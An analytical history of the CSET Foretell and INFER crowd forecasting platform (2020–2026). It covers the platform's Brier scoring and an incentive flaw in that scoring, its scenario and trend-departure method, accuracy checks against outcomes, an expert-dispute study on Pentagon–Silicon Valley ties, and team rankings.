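# CSET Foretell and INFER: a philanthropy-funded forecasting platform for technology and security policy, 2020 to 2026

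## Why Georgetown opened a forecasting platform, and who paid for it (2019 to 2020)

Foretell was a public website where volunteers estimated how likely future events in technology and international security were. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened it as a pilot in 2020. In January 2022 it became INFER, a programme at the University of Maryland. It moved to the research organisation RAND in 2024 and had closed by August 2026.

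### How a crowd makes a forecast

Crowd forecasting combines many people's estimates of the same event into one. It needs questions that can be settled later without an argument. In the summer of 2020, for example, Foretell's staff asked whether China or the United States would withdraw from their January trade truce by 31 August. Because the question named an agreement and a date, anyone could look up the answer on 1 September. If the staff had asked whether relations would "get worse", reasonable people could have disagreed about the result.

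Each forecaster enters a probability between 0 and 100 percent, adds a few lines of reasoning, and revises the number as news arrives. The site combines these numbers into a crowd forecast. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), written for the same website under its last owner, the crowd forecast was at first the mean of all individual forecasts, and people with good track records would get extra weight "over time". INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) already contained the same promise, so either the site had not made the change by 2024 or nobody had updated the page. Once the outcome is clear, the staff resolve the question by recording what happened, and the software scores everyone who took part.

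The usual score is the Brier score, which weather forecasters also use. For a yes/no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gave the truce a 25 percent chance of collapsing and it held. Her score is (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. If it had collapsed, she would have scored (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this version, which runs from 0 to 1. Cultivate Labs, which supplied Foretell's software, adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no", so the same two forecasts score 0.125 and 1.125, and the worst possible score is 2.

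A low Brier score may only mean that a forecaster picked easy questions. Foretell therefore compared people with others on the same question, using what the site called a relative Brier score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, wrote out Cultivate Labs' formula after running tournaments of their own on its software:

relative Brier score = (1/T) × the sum, over the days a forecaster was active, of (her Brier score that day − the median forecaster's Brier score that day)

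T is the number of days the question was open. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the median. For example, a question stays open for two days and ends in "yes". Anna says 75 percent on both days and Ben says 25 percent on both. On the second day Carla joins at 75 percent and Dan at 25 percent. A 75 percent forecast scores 0.125 a day and a 25 percent forecast scores 1.125, so the median on each day is 0.625. Anna finishes on −0.5 and Carla, who was right on only one of the two days, on −0.25. Ben gets +0.5 and Dan +0.25. Schuler and colleagues objected to the last two scores because Dan ranks above Ben, even though he made the same mistake with an extra day's information.

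Foretell's help page calls the leaderboard figure "cumulative", and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, confirm that Foretell added up scores across questions, while some other schemes average them. Michael Page, who led the project, also forecast on it, and the profile that the RAND Forecasting Initiative kept online under his name lists twelve questions from the first year. He beat the median on nine of them, mostly by small margins. He scored +0.523 on whether private messages from the July 2020 Twitter hack would leak by early November, and that miss cancelled about two thirds of his combined gain on the nine. His total comes to about −0.18.

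Summing scores gives forecasters a reason to answer every question, even those they know nothing about, by copying the crowd. Under averaging, they do better to skip questions on which the crowd is already nearly certain, because they can gain little and their average suffers. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the crowd's mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. If one person says 40 percent, another says 80 and the event happens, their scores on Cultivate Labs' scale, where lower is better, are 0.72 and 0.08. Those average 0.40, while the mean forecast of 60 percent scores 0.32. The same arithmetic explains much of why crowds forecast well. The proof does not quite hold for a score that subtracts the median. If two people say 90 percent, a third says 0 and the event happens, someone who copies the mean of 60 percent does much worse than the median forecaster.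 Over many questions, though, copying was probably still worth the small effort.

Their more serious complaint was that the score was not "proper". Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering what she really believes. The trouble comes from the division by T, because T is shorter when a question ends early. Take a question that is due to run for a year, about an event with a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of the second week and no chance afterwards. A forecaster enters p for those two weeks and 0 from then on. If the event happens, the question closes, the two weeks count as the whole of it, and her penalty is (1 − p)². If it does not happen, those two weeks count for only 2/52 of the year and the penalty is (2/52)p². Her expected penalty is therefore

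0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is smallest when p is about 0.74. She believes 10 percent and the rule rewards her for entering 74. Subtracting the median does not help, since her own entry hardly moves it.

At least one leading forecaster on Foretell had noticed a similar problem. On a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook on antitrust grounds before January 2025, he commented that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when he would probably no longer care. Still, the flaw affects only questions that can close early. Eight of the twelve questions on Page's list concerned quantities over a fixed period, such as the number of job postings in a quarter, which mostly removes the incentive to exaggerate.

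### The tournament and the gap it left

The case for taking such crowds seriously came largely from a tournament that the US government paid for. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, ran the four-year Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament to find the best methods for estimating the likelihood of geopolitical events between a month and a year ahead. It ran from 2011 to 2015, according to *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020). The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. According to *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), it did so by recruiting thousands of volunteers, training them to forecast and aggregating their judgments. The team also identified the top one or two percent as "superforecasters", who, Pineda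 writes, consistently beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Teams that debated their forecasts did better than people working alone.

The results had a limitation for policymakers. Tetlock, Mellers and their colleague Peter Scoblic themselves wrote, in a passage that Page and colleagues quote, that the precision that makes a question resolvable "precludes asking 'big' questions". An official deciding on export controls wants to know whether the United States and China are heading into a cold war, which is too vague a question to resolve. Forecasters can predict whether trade between the two countries will fall below a given figure by December, but even a very accurate answer to that question may be of little use to her.

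Tetlock's remedy, which he set out in a 2017 paper for IARPA, was to ask short-term questions in clusters. Each question would be narrow enough to resolve, and together the answers should make one side of a large debate more plausible. For example, if trade falls, very few visas go to Chinese nationals and military incidents become more frequent, a cold war looks more likely, even though none of these would persuade anybody alone. Most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the questions rather than forecasting the answers. A cluster that leaves out something important, or counts the same thing three times, can mislead even if the crowd forecasts every question well.

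### Foretell at its launch

CSET set out to try a simplified form of this idea. The site's records date its first season from 24 February 2020, and the public announcement followed on 8 June. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes the aim as using crowd forecasts and data to help predict the "technology-security landscape" of 2025. The occasion was the pandemic, when experts were predicting a new cold war, the exposure of weaknesses in Xi Jinping's rule, or homes that doubled as schools and doctors' surgeries. Some of these predictions conflicted, and CSET wanted to turn them into forecasts that people could check.

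The method has three levels. A scenario describes some part of the world three to seven years ahead. Predictors are trends, stated in plain language, that would show the world moving towards the scenario, such as rising tension between the United States and China. Each predictor has several metrics, which can be measured within three to eighteen months. For tension, CSET suggested total trade between the two countries by the end of 2020 and the likelihood of military conflict in the South China Sea by the end of September. Forecasters predicted only the metrics. Subject experts from inside or outside CSET proposed the scenarios and predictors, and anyone could suggest a metric. CSET then compared the crowd's forecasts with past trends, using a measure it called trend departure.

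Page and colleagues saw two uses for the results. Analysts who disagreed about the future could identify which measurable facts they disagreed about, such as how an export control would affect American chip makers. The forecasts could also serve as a warning system. Two officials may disagree about whether a bad scenario is coming and still agree on what to do if it is, and constant monitoring of dozens of metrics would show them when to reassess. Both uses depend on somebody in government reading the forecasts. The three presented Foretell as a proof of concept and wrote that it would need more metrics, more forecasters and enough interest from policymakers to reach its potential.

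The project was small and relied on an outside contractor, Cultivate Labs. CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry* lists Page, a research fellow, as project lead. Cultivate Labs built and maintained the platform and worked with CSET to recruit and retain forecasters. The company also ran the software for Good Judgment Open, the public forecasting site that grew out of Tetlock's project, so Foretell started with tested software and its scoring rule. Vanessa Pineda, Cultivate Labs' director of professional services, wrote much of the advice to forecasters on Foretell's blog.

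By October 2020 Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. But in November Pineda reported that just over 500 people had accuracy scores, based on 20 resolved questions. That is very few for telling skill from luck, and she wrote that the site was still a long way from being able to identify superforecasters. The leading forecasters she interviewed were not specialists in the subjects of their questions. One was a master's student in computer science who had never made probability forecasts before. Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher in Austria, was in first place. A few months later he co-wrote the paper that identified the fault in the scoring rule.

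### The money behind CSET

One donor had recently funded the creation of CSET, Foretell's parent think tank. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown to launch CSET. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had previously run IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament, and who later led RAND. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science and a co-author of *Future Indices*, had also worked at IARPA, as a programme manager, and both men were already familiar with crowd forecasting.

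In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy justified the grant by arguing that governments would soon face large decisions about artificial intelligence and would need good advice. The listed goals are to assess technology in countries of interest to US policymakers, write reports and briefings, and train people for policy work; they do not include forecasting. The funder worried that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early. The case for the grant also depended so heavily on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would reconsider its support if he left.

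Open Philanthropy lists a further $8 million in January 2021, and that August it recommended another $38.92 million over three years, both for general support. With the founding grant, the total is just under $102 million. CSET put the August increase at $42 million, and neither organisation explained the $3 million difference. CSET gave its total funding for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100 million. It also thanked the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown itself, without saying how much each had given.

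How much of this went to Foretell is unknown. No published grant or budget line mentions the platform, and the sums above were for CSET as a whole, which by 2021 had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Only the founding grant could have helped pay for the launch, since Open Philanthropy made the other two after the site was running. Murdick, by then CSET's director, said that the funding let researchers choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. It also meant CSET could start a forecasting pilot without a separate grant, which is probably why Foretell appears so little in the accounts.

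## Using forecasts to judge scenarios for 2025, and the first accuracy test (October 2020 to March 2021)

Page and colleagues published *Future Indices* in October 2020 to try the whole method on one example. They used forecasts of events a few months away to judge which of three scenarios for 2025 was becoming more likely. Axios previewed the brief on 17 October in *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) and gave its release date as 19 October. Five months later, Page checked how accurate Foretell's forecasts had been.

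### Three scenarios and a missing fourth

Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, started from two uncertainties: tension between the United States and China, and the fortunes of the artificial intelligence industry. Each could go up or down, which gives four combinations. They wrote scenarios for three of them:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance.** Tension rises and the AI industry booms. Defence budgets grow, and government and industry fight over foreign talent, trade and security restrictions.
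- **Virtually Integrated.** Tension eases and the industry booms. Companies that began hiring remotely during the pandemic keep doing so and recruit from all over the world.
- **Domestic & Securitized.** Tension rises and the industry declines in a weak economy. The two countries almost completely stop trading, and defence money replaces private money for speculative AI research.

The scenarios leave out the combination of calmer relations and a declining AI industry. Aiken and Page first omitted it because they thought its most likely cause would be an "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the technology, which would also make AI matter less to security. By October, Page and colleagues instead omitted it because, after consulting experts, they judged it unlikely.

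A policy that works in every scenario costs more than one designed for a single scenario, so an official who knew that one scenario was becoming much more likely could spend less on preparing for the others.

### From a scenario to a number

Page and colleagues first broke each scenario into predictors. For Domestic & Securitized these included more tension with China, more defence spending on AI research and less skilled migration. They then chose metrics for each predictor. Tension had four:

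- total trade in goods between the two countries
- the share of O visas going to Chinese nationals (O visas are for people of "extraordinary ability", their assistants and their families)
- the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China
- the number of times Japan sent up fighters against Chinese military aircraft

Next they collected past values of each metric, showed them to the forecasters and asked for future ones. They also ran the past values through exponential smoothing, a formula that extends a trend and gives recent values more weight. This produced the projection and a 95 percent confidence interval around it, which should contain the actual value 19 times out of 20 if the past is a good guide. The two forecasts then go into one measure:

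trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the confidence interval

The crowd expected $505 billion of trade in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval around the projection was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was −142/156, or about −0.9. Page and colleagues entered it as +0.9 because they counted less trade as more tension. The interval extends half its width on either side of the projection, so a departure of more than 0.5 in either direction falls outside it.

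The last step was to average the metrics. The four for tension scored 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for Japanese airspace:

(0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.6

An analyst who thought trade mattered most could give it half the weight, airspace a tenth and the other two a fifth each:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.8

Page and colleagues' own trade example casts doubt on their argument that technical choices of this kind should matter little because the method looks only for big changes. In 2019 trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion, a departure of 1.5. That fall then widened the interval for later years. With the 2019 interval, the forecast for 2021 would have scored 2.0 instead of 0.9. A warning system built this way becomes less sensitive just after a shock, when officials may need it most.

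The index would also largely miss a scenario that existing trends were already bringing about, because it measures departures from those trends. If defence spending on AI had grown by a tenth every year and forecasters expected the same again, the trend departure would be zero, even though spending was rising as two of the scenarios require.

### What the crowd favoured

The predictors scored 0.6 for tension, 0.2 for defence investment in AI research, 0.2 for commercial investment, −0.3 for skilled migration and 5.2 for remote technology work. Page and colleagues concluded that the world was moving away from the Virtually Integrated scenario, because tension and defence investment were both above trend. They called the other two scenarios a close contest, but thought the small rise in commercial investment favoured Tense Economic-Security Balance.

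Page and colleagues did not average the predictors into a score for each scenario, because they had too few and the choice of predictors would magnify any errors. Averaging would have led to a different conclusion. Counting each predictor as positive where it fits a scenario and negative where it conflicts gives about 0.9 for Virtually Integrated, 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized. The 5.2 for remote work dominates these scores. They were right to distrust such scores, but they looked mainly at the direction of each predictor instead, which treats 5.2 much like 0.2.

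The scenario they leaned towards came closest. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) puts global venture investment at a record $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including $122 billion for OpenAI. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts 1,319 Defense Department AI contracts in 2026, up from 254 in 2022. Tension with China was high too. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent, then cut them the next month. One part of Virtually Integrated also came true. *Remote Work across Jobs, Companies, and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the pandemic's shift to remote work as enduring.

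This is only weak support for the method. Two of the three scenarios had rising tension, and a departure of 0.2 separated them in the forecasts. Aiken and Page had also listed eight predictors for Tense Economic-Security Balance, but they had no metric for three of them and were asking readers for ideas.

### The test on 16 metrics

By March 2021 Foretell had resolved 16 questions about metrics, and CSET compared the crowd's mean forecast on each with the projection. For trade in 2020, for example, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. In units of the $151 billion interval, the crowd had forecast a departure of −0.8 and the actual departure was −0.5, so the crowd's error was 0.3. The projection's error was 0.5, because a projection is a forecast of zero departure.

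| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast | Crowd's error | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote jobs for software engineers | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | Crowd |
| Chinese share of O-1 visas | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | Crowd |
| News articles on privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| AI publications relative to job postings | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Crowd |
| Unfavourable US views of China | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Crowd |
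| Trade between the US and China | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Crowd |
| Negative coverage of facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Defense Department AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | Tie |
| Funding of facial recognition firms | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | Tie |
| Number of AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Funding of private technology firms | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Projection |
| Defense Department AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Crowd |
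| Machine-learning jobs | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Revenue of the largest technology firms | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Tie |
| Startup funding | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Computer vision's share of papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Projection |

The crowd's mean error was 0.28, and the projection's was 0.54. If differences below 0.1 count as ties, the crowd won nine times, lost twice and tied five times.

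CSET highlighted the two misses on facial recognition. Forecasters had expected funding and controversy to stay on trend, but both fell well below it. CSET took this as a sign that conventional wisdom had overrated the technology. But the projection was about as wrong as the crowd, so both rows are ties.

CSET cautioned in the post that the sample was small, that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered. According to the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, people could forecast remote job postings for the third quarter of 2020 until 23 September, a week before the quarter ended, and the question on trade in 2020 ran from 30 May to 28 September of that year. For the questions most exposed to this problem, CSET also tried using an earlier crowd forecast and found no material difference, but it did not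 name the questions. It promised to close future questions before the period they covered began.

A less favourable version of the same post is still on CSET's own website, titled *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*. In that version, the crowd's error is 0.34, the projection's is 0.56 in one place and 0.55 in another, and the crowd has eight wins and three losses. CSET also wrote that defence spending on AI contracts was below the projection, but in the table above it is higher than the projection.

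The likely explanation is late data. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's page for a follow-up question, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021), contracts can take up to 90 days to appear in the federal database. The RAND Forecasting Initiative records that the original question did not resolve until 26 April 2021, a month after the post. An early value of about −0.6 for that row, instead of 0.4, would explain both changed averages and the extra loss. If so, revising one of the 16 numbers visibly changed the result.

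### How strong the result is

The following calculations use the rounded figures in CSET's table but are not CSET's own. Remote software jobs and O-1 visas account for about half of the crowd's total advantage over the projection. Without them, the crowd still has the lower mean error, at about 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the projection. CSET's table also mistakenly lists a projection error of 0.5 for AI publications relative to job postings, where the actual departure of −0.9 implies an error of 0.9. The reported mean of 0.54 is consistent with 0.9, so the mistake did not affect the overall result.

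A sign test counts wins and ignores their size. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as nine to two, in either direction, would occur about 7 percent of the time. For the eight-to-three version, the figure is about 23 percent. Both figures make the evidence for the crowd look stronger than it is, because the test treats the 11 untied metrics as independent. Several of them moved with the pandemic, and two depend on the number of AI publications.

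The larger problem is that the test compared forecasters, who could read the news, with a formula that used only each metric's past values. Fortune (2021) reported that the United States granted 808 student visas to people from mainland China in the six months to September 2020, 99 percent fewer than a year before, while travel restrictions were in force and consulates were closed. Anyone who knew about the closures could guess that O-1 visas would fall too. For the question on remote work, CSET's *Tech Jobs are Going Remote; UK Leads the Way* gave forecasters data up to June 2020 on the day the question opened.

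The projection's intervals also show how badly it suited that year. Five of the 16 actual values were more than 0.5 from the projection, outside a range that should have missed only about one. Beating the projection shows that the crowd noticed the pandemic and adjusted by roughly the right amount, which is useful but not very demanding. A fairer test would have included another simple rule, such as repeating the latest value. CSET gave trade as $560 billion in both 2019 and 2020, so that rule would have beaten both the crowd and the projection on this metric.

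### How the forecasts for 2021 turned out

Several questions on the brief's metrics covered periods that ran into or through 2021. One was about how many times Japan would send up fighters against Chinese military aircraft. The RAND Forecasting Initiative shows the crowd finishing with 81 percent on the correct range, but that question stayed open until the end of the period it covered. On six others, forecasters had to judge how long the pandemic's effects would last. The initiative's archive has these six results on its pages for trade, O visas, opinion of China, technology revenue, job postings and H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. Each question offered five ranges, so someone with no information could have put 20 percent on each.

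| Metric | Crowd's likeliest range | What happened | Chance the crowd gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China trade, 2021 | $480–560 billion | Over $640 billion | 9% |
| Chinese share of O visas, year to September 2021 | 3.5–5% | Under 2% | 9% |
| Unfavourable US views of China, 2021 | 73–80% | 73–80% | 35% |
| Revenue of five technology firms, first half of 2021 | $540–590 billion | Over $590 billion | 18% |
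| US machine-learning job postings, first quarter of 2021 | 38,000–46,000 | 60,006 | 11% |
| New H-1B visas for the same firms, year to September 2021 | Under 5,000 or 5,000–7,500 | 10,000–12,500 | 12% |

On five of the six questions, the crowd gave the correct range a probability of less than 20 percent. Four of these errors came from underestimating the recovery. On visas, opinion and revenue, the crowd at least departed from the projection in the right direction. But trade, the brief's main example of a departure from trend, ended in the same range as the projection of $647 billion. The question's background text may have contributed to the error on trade. According to that text, trade in the first eight months of 2020 put the year on pace for $498 billion, and the crowd's forecast for 2021 was only slightly higher.

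The visa forecast went wrong for a different reason. CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China* reported that the crowd expected Chinese nationals to get 3.5 percent of O visas if Donald Trump won the 2020 election and 5.5 percent if Joe Biden did. Biden won, and the share fell below 2 percent. The forecasters had a reasonable view of how the candidates differed, but other influences on visas, probably including the pandemic, mattered more than who won.

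Bad data spoiled several other questions. The 5.2 for remote work came from a question about early 2021. According to the question's page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, staff added a figure of 11.6 percent for the third quarter of 2020 on 20 October, but the correct figure was 8.4 percent. They later cancelled the question because the error had probably inflated the forecasts, although the brief was due out the day before the wrong figure was added. They also cancelled the follow-up question on defence contracts after losing access to the data. The one on defence grants was cancelled, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, because the supplier had filled in past values. Page and colleagues hoped to monitor dozens of metrics continuously, which would have required much more reliable data.

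They had also promised to study the crowd's accuracy "relative to subject-matter experts" during the rest of the pilot. That would have been a much better test than the projection, because the experts, like the crowd, knew about the pandemic. CSET does not seem to have published such a comparison, and no post title on its blog up to August 2021 mentions one. CSET did later collect forecasts from experts and officials, but *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* presents them as a record of what each group expected, to help people notice surprises, rather than as a test of who was more accurate.

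## Testing the crowd on an expert dispute, and ranking the forecasters (2021)

Foretell's first method began with scenarios that CSET researchers had written. In 2021 Page began instead with a dispute among experts over whether the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would improve over the next five years. Google employees had protested the company's military work in 2018, and experts disagreed about how serious the rift was. Page hoped that the crowd could act as a trusted third party and settle some such disagreements. CSET published the study in December 2021.

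### From a dispute to 19 metrics

Page sought out people with a professional interest in the question, whom he called stakeholders, and 17 of them completed his survey. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and employees of Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic. In interviews, Page asked people to imagine that the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected and to give the likeliest reasons. From the answers he drew six factors:

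- Chinese military aggression
- China's technological capabilities
- the strength of the US technology industry
- political polarisation in the United States
- Americans' distrust of the military and the government
- protests by Silicon Valley employees

He also chose two outcome measures to describe the relationship itself: the business the two sides do with each other and the Pentagon's access to technical talent. All eight were too broad to forecast, so CSET represented them with 19 metrics. One metric for Chinese aggression was the chance that China would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months.

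Between August and 4 November 2021, 382 people on Foretell made more than 2,700 forecasts of these metrics, and CSET averaged the forecasts. On most metrics, the stakeholders instead picked one of five bands around a projection of past values, from "much below trend" to "much above trend", and CSET counted each choice as the midpoint of its band. For example, one vote for "on trend" (the 50th percentile of the projection) and one for "above trend" (the 78th) averaged to the 64th percentile, which CSET converted into dollars or another unit. This saved the stakeholders time, but unlike the crowd, they could not forecast a value far outside the projection's range.

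### Disagreeing about events and about their meaning

Ten of the 17, here called the optimists, expected the relationship to improve. Of the other seven, the sceptics, five expected it to stay the same and two expected it to get worse.

Two people can disagree about the relationship in two ways. Suppose both think that Chinese aggression would push technology companies towards the Pentagon, but only one expects more aggression. CSET calls this a forecast disagreement, and a good forecast could narrow it. Suppose instead that both expect the technology industry to boom, but one thinks that richer companies will have more to offer the military, and the other thinks that they will no longer need its money. This is a factor disagreement, and no forecast of the industry's revenue can settle it, because they already agree about the revenue.

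The stakeholders mostly agreed about how the factors would affect the relationship. Of the 17, 14 thought that more Chinese aggression would improve it, and 13 thought that more employee protests would harm it. They disagreed about the strength of the technology industry, with four expecting a stronger industry to help and five expecting it to hurt. The four who expected it to help were all optimists, but the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

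### Three significant differences

The clearest forecast disagreement concerned the value of Pentagon contracts with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021), the total was $878 million in the year to March 2021. The optimists' average forecast for the year to June 2024 was $1.9 billion, more than double. The sceptics forecast $1.4 billion, and so did the crowd, so CSET counted the crowd as agreeing with the sceptics. (A table at the end of the study has $1.3 billion for the sceptics, which does not change the result.)

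The half-billion-dollar gap looks larger than the disagreement behind it. Page and Aiken (2021) had reported the stakeholders' forecasts that August in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* The optimists were at the 76th percentile of the projection and the sceptics at the 69th, so both groups were above trend. A gap of about seven percentile points would appear if two of the seven sceptics ticked "on trend" and everybody else ticked "above trend".

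The groups also differed significantly on the share of Americans with low confidence in the military and on the five companies' revenue, and the crowd again came closer to the sceptics on both. The crowd put the chance of an organised employee protest at one of the five companies within a year at 25 percent, lower than either the optimists (38 percent) or the sceptics (56 percent). Individual stakeholders' forecasts had ranged from 8 to 95 percent.

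### What happened

When CSET published the study, nobody knew who was right. The dates have since passed, and some of the results are known:

| Metric | Optimists | Sceptics | Crowd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with five technology firms, year to June 2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | Never resolved |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
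| Revenue of the five firms, year to June 2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Employee protest within a year | 38% | 56% | 25% | Never resolved |
| China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months | 13% | 21% | 8% | Did not happen |

On confidence in the military, the crowd and the sceptics were closer, but both were seven points too low. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) shows 27 percent of Americans with "some" confidence and 11 percent with "very little", the two answers that CSET counted as low. The crowd had expected the figure not to change, so repeating the latest poll would have been as accurate. The two groups were also only three points apart, within Gallup's four-point margin of error, so this poll can't reliably show which was right.

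Revenue was lower than anyone had forecast. The companies' quarterly reports for the year to June 2024 add up to $1.71 trillion, with about $604 billion from Amazon, $386 billion from Apple, $328 billion from Alphabet, $245 billion from Microsoft and $150 billion from Facebook, by then called Meta. The crowd and the sceptics were too high by about $0.6 trillion and the optimists by about $0.9 trillion. The crowd later improved, cutting its forecast to $1.94 trillion by August 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021). The question was still awaiting resolution.

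Foretell's staff cancelled the contracts question in January 2022 after losing access to the data. The result might not have revealed much about the relationship anyway, because the database recorded only money the Pentagon had formally committed. In a summary published by Brown University, Gonzalez cites an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022. That averages at least $5.6 billion a year, more than six times the figure Foretell was using for all five companies. The estimate covers more agencies and probably counts contracts differently, but the gap is still large.

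The protest question has no recorded result either. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* (2022) lists it as suspended.

### Could the crowd settle the dispute?

The crowd picked the more accurate side on the two significant differences with a known outcome. This is a good start for using the crowd as an arbiter, but several weaknesses make the result less persuasive.

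With 19 comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. If the metrics were independent, it would produce three or more about 7 percent of the time. The groups were also very small. Two of the 17 people worked at CSET, and both commented on the December study before publication. One of them, Catherine Aiken, had co-written the August report.

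The crowd also had newer data than the stakeholders on some metrics. These figures, for the second quarter of 2021, showed funding of private technology companies up 25 percent on the previous quarter and startup funding up 29 percent. The crowd's higher forecasts on both metrics therefore reflect the newer data as well as any difference in judgment.

CSET claims in its summary that the crowd was closer to the sceptics more often than to the optimists, but its own table does not support this. Of the 13 metrics for which the table gives separate forecasts for the two groups, the crowd was closer to the sceptics on five and to the optimists on seven, with one too close to call. On eight of the 13, the crowd's forecast was outside the range between the two groups' averages, as it was on protests. The crowd may have been right on those eight, but it was giving a third opinion rather than choosing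 between the two sides.

Of the three significant differences, only confidence in the military remains a possible cause of the disagreement. The survey defined an improvement as more exchange of information, technology and talent between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. People who expect more exchange will naturally expect more contracts, so the difference in contract forecasts largely restates the disagreement. Stakeholders disputed the meaning of the factor that includes revenue, so CSET drew no conclusion from revenue about the relationship.

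Growing distrust seems to have had a weak effect. Most stakeholders thought it would harm the relationship, and low confidence in the military rose well above both groups' forecasts, yet the Pentagon and technology companies did more business together. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud-computing deal worth up to $9 billion among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Fortune, 2022). Google had promised after the 2018 protests not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. A former employee who had resigned over the earlier military project said that workers had less influence than they once did (Fortune, 2026).

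By the survey's definition, the optimists were probably right about the relationship, even though the crowd had sided with the sceptics on all three significant differences. The crowd's forecasts were not the main problem. Forecasters can judge the parts of a dispute correctly and still favour the wrong side if those parts have little to do with the outcome.

Page had also made the more modest claim that stakeholders could use the forecasts to focus their debate, reconsider views that were far from everyone else's and notice when events surprised them. He acknowledged that the metrics missed things the stakeholders thought critical, including the Pentagon's culture, AI regulation and the obstacles facing companies new to defence work. He recommended combining forecasts with methods such as scenario planning.

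### The case for conditional forecasts

Page's main proposal for improving the method was to add conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy and if it does not. Suppose two officials disagree about an export control because one expects it to halve a rival's chip production and the other expects no effect. Forecasters could estimate production with and without the control, and the difference between the estimates would directly inform the decision. The officials would also have a record of what they had expected.

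However, only one of the two forecasts can resolve. Foretell had already met this problem with its visa forecasts for the 2020 election. Biden won, so nobody could check the forecast for a Trump victory. The difference between two conditional forecasts may also have little to do with the policy's effect. If a government is likely to impose the control only when its rival is already expanding quickly, forecasters may correctly expect higher production with the control than without it, even if the control would not raise production.

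### Samotsvety and the team rankings

Foretell also ranked its forecasters, individually and in teams. One team, Samotsvety, dominated the first two seasons. Its members on the platform were Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. They report these team scores, where lower is better:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Pro Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
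| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

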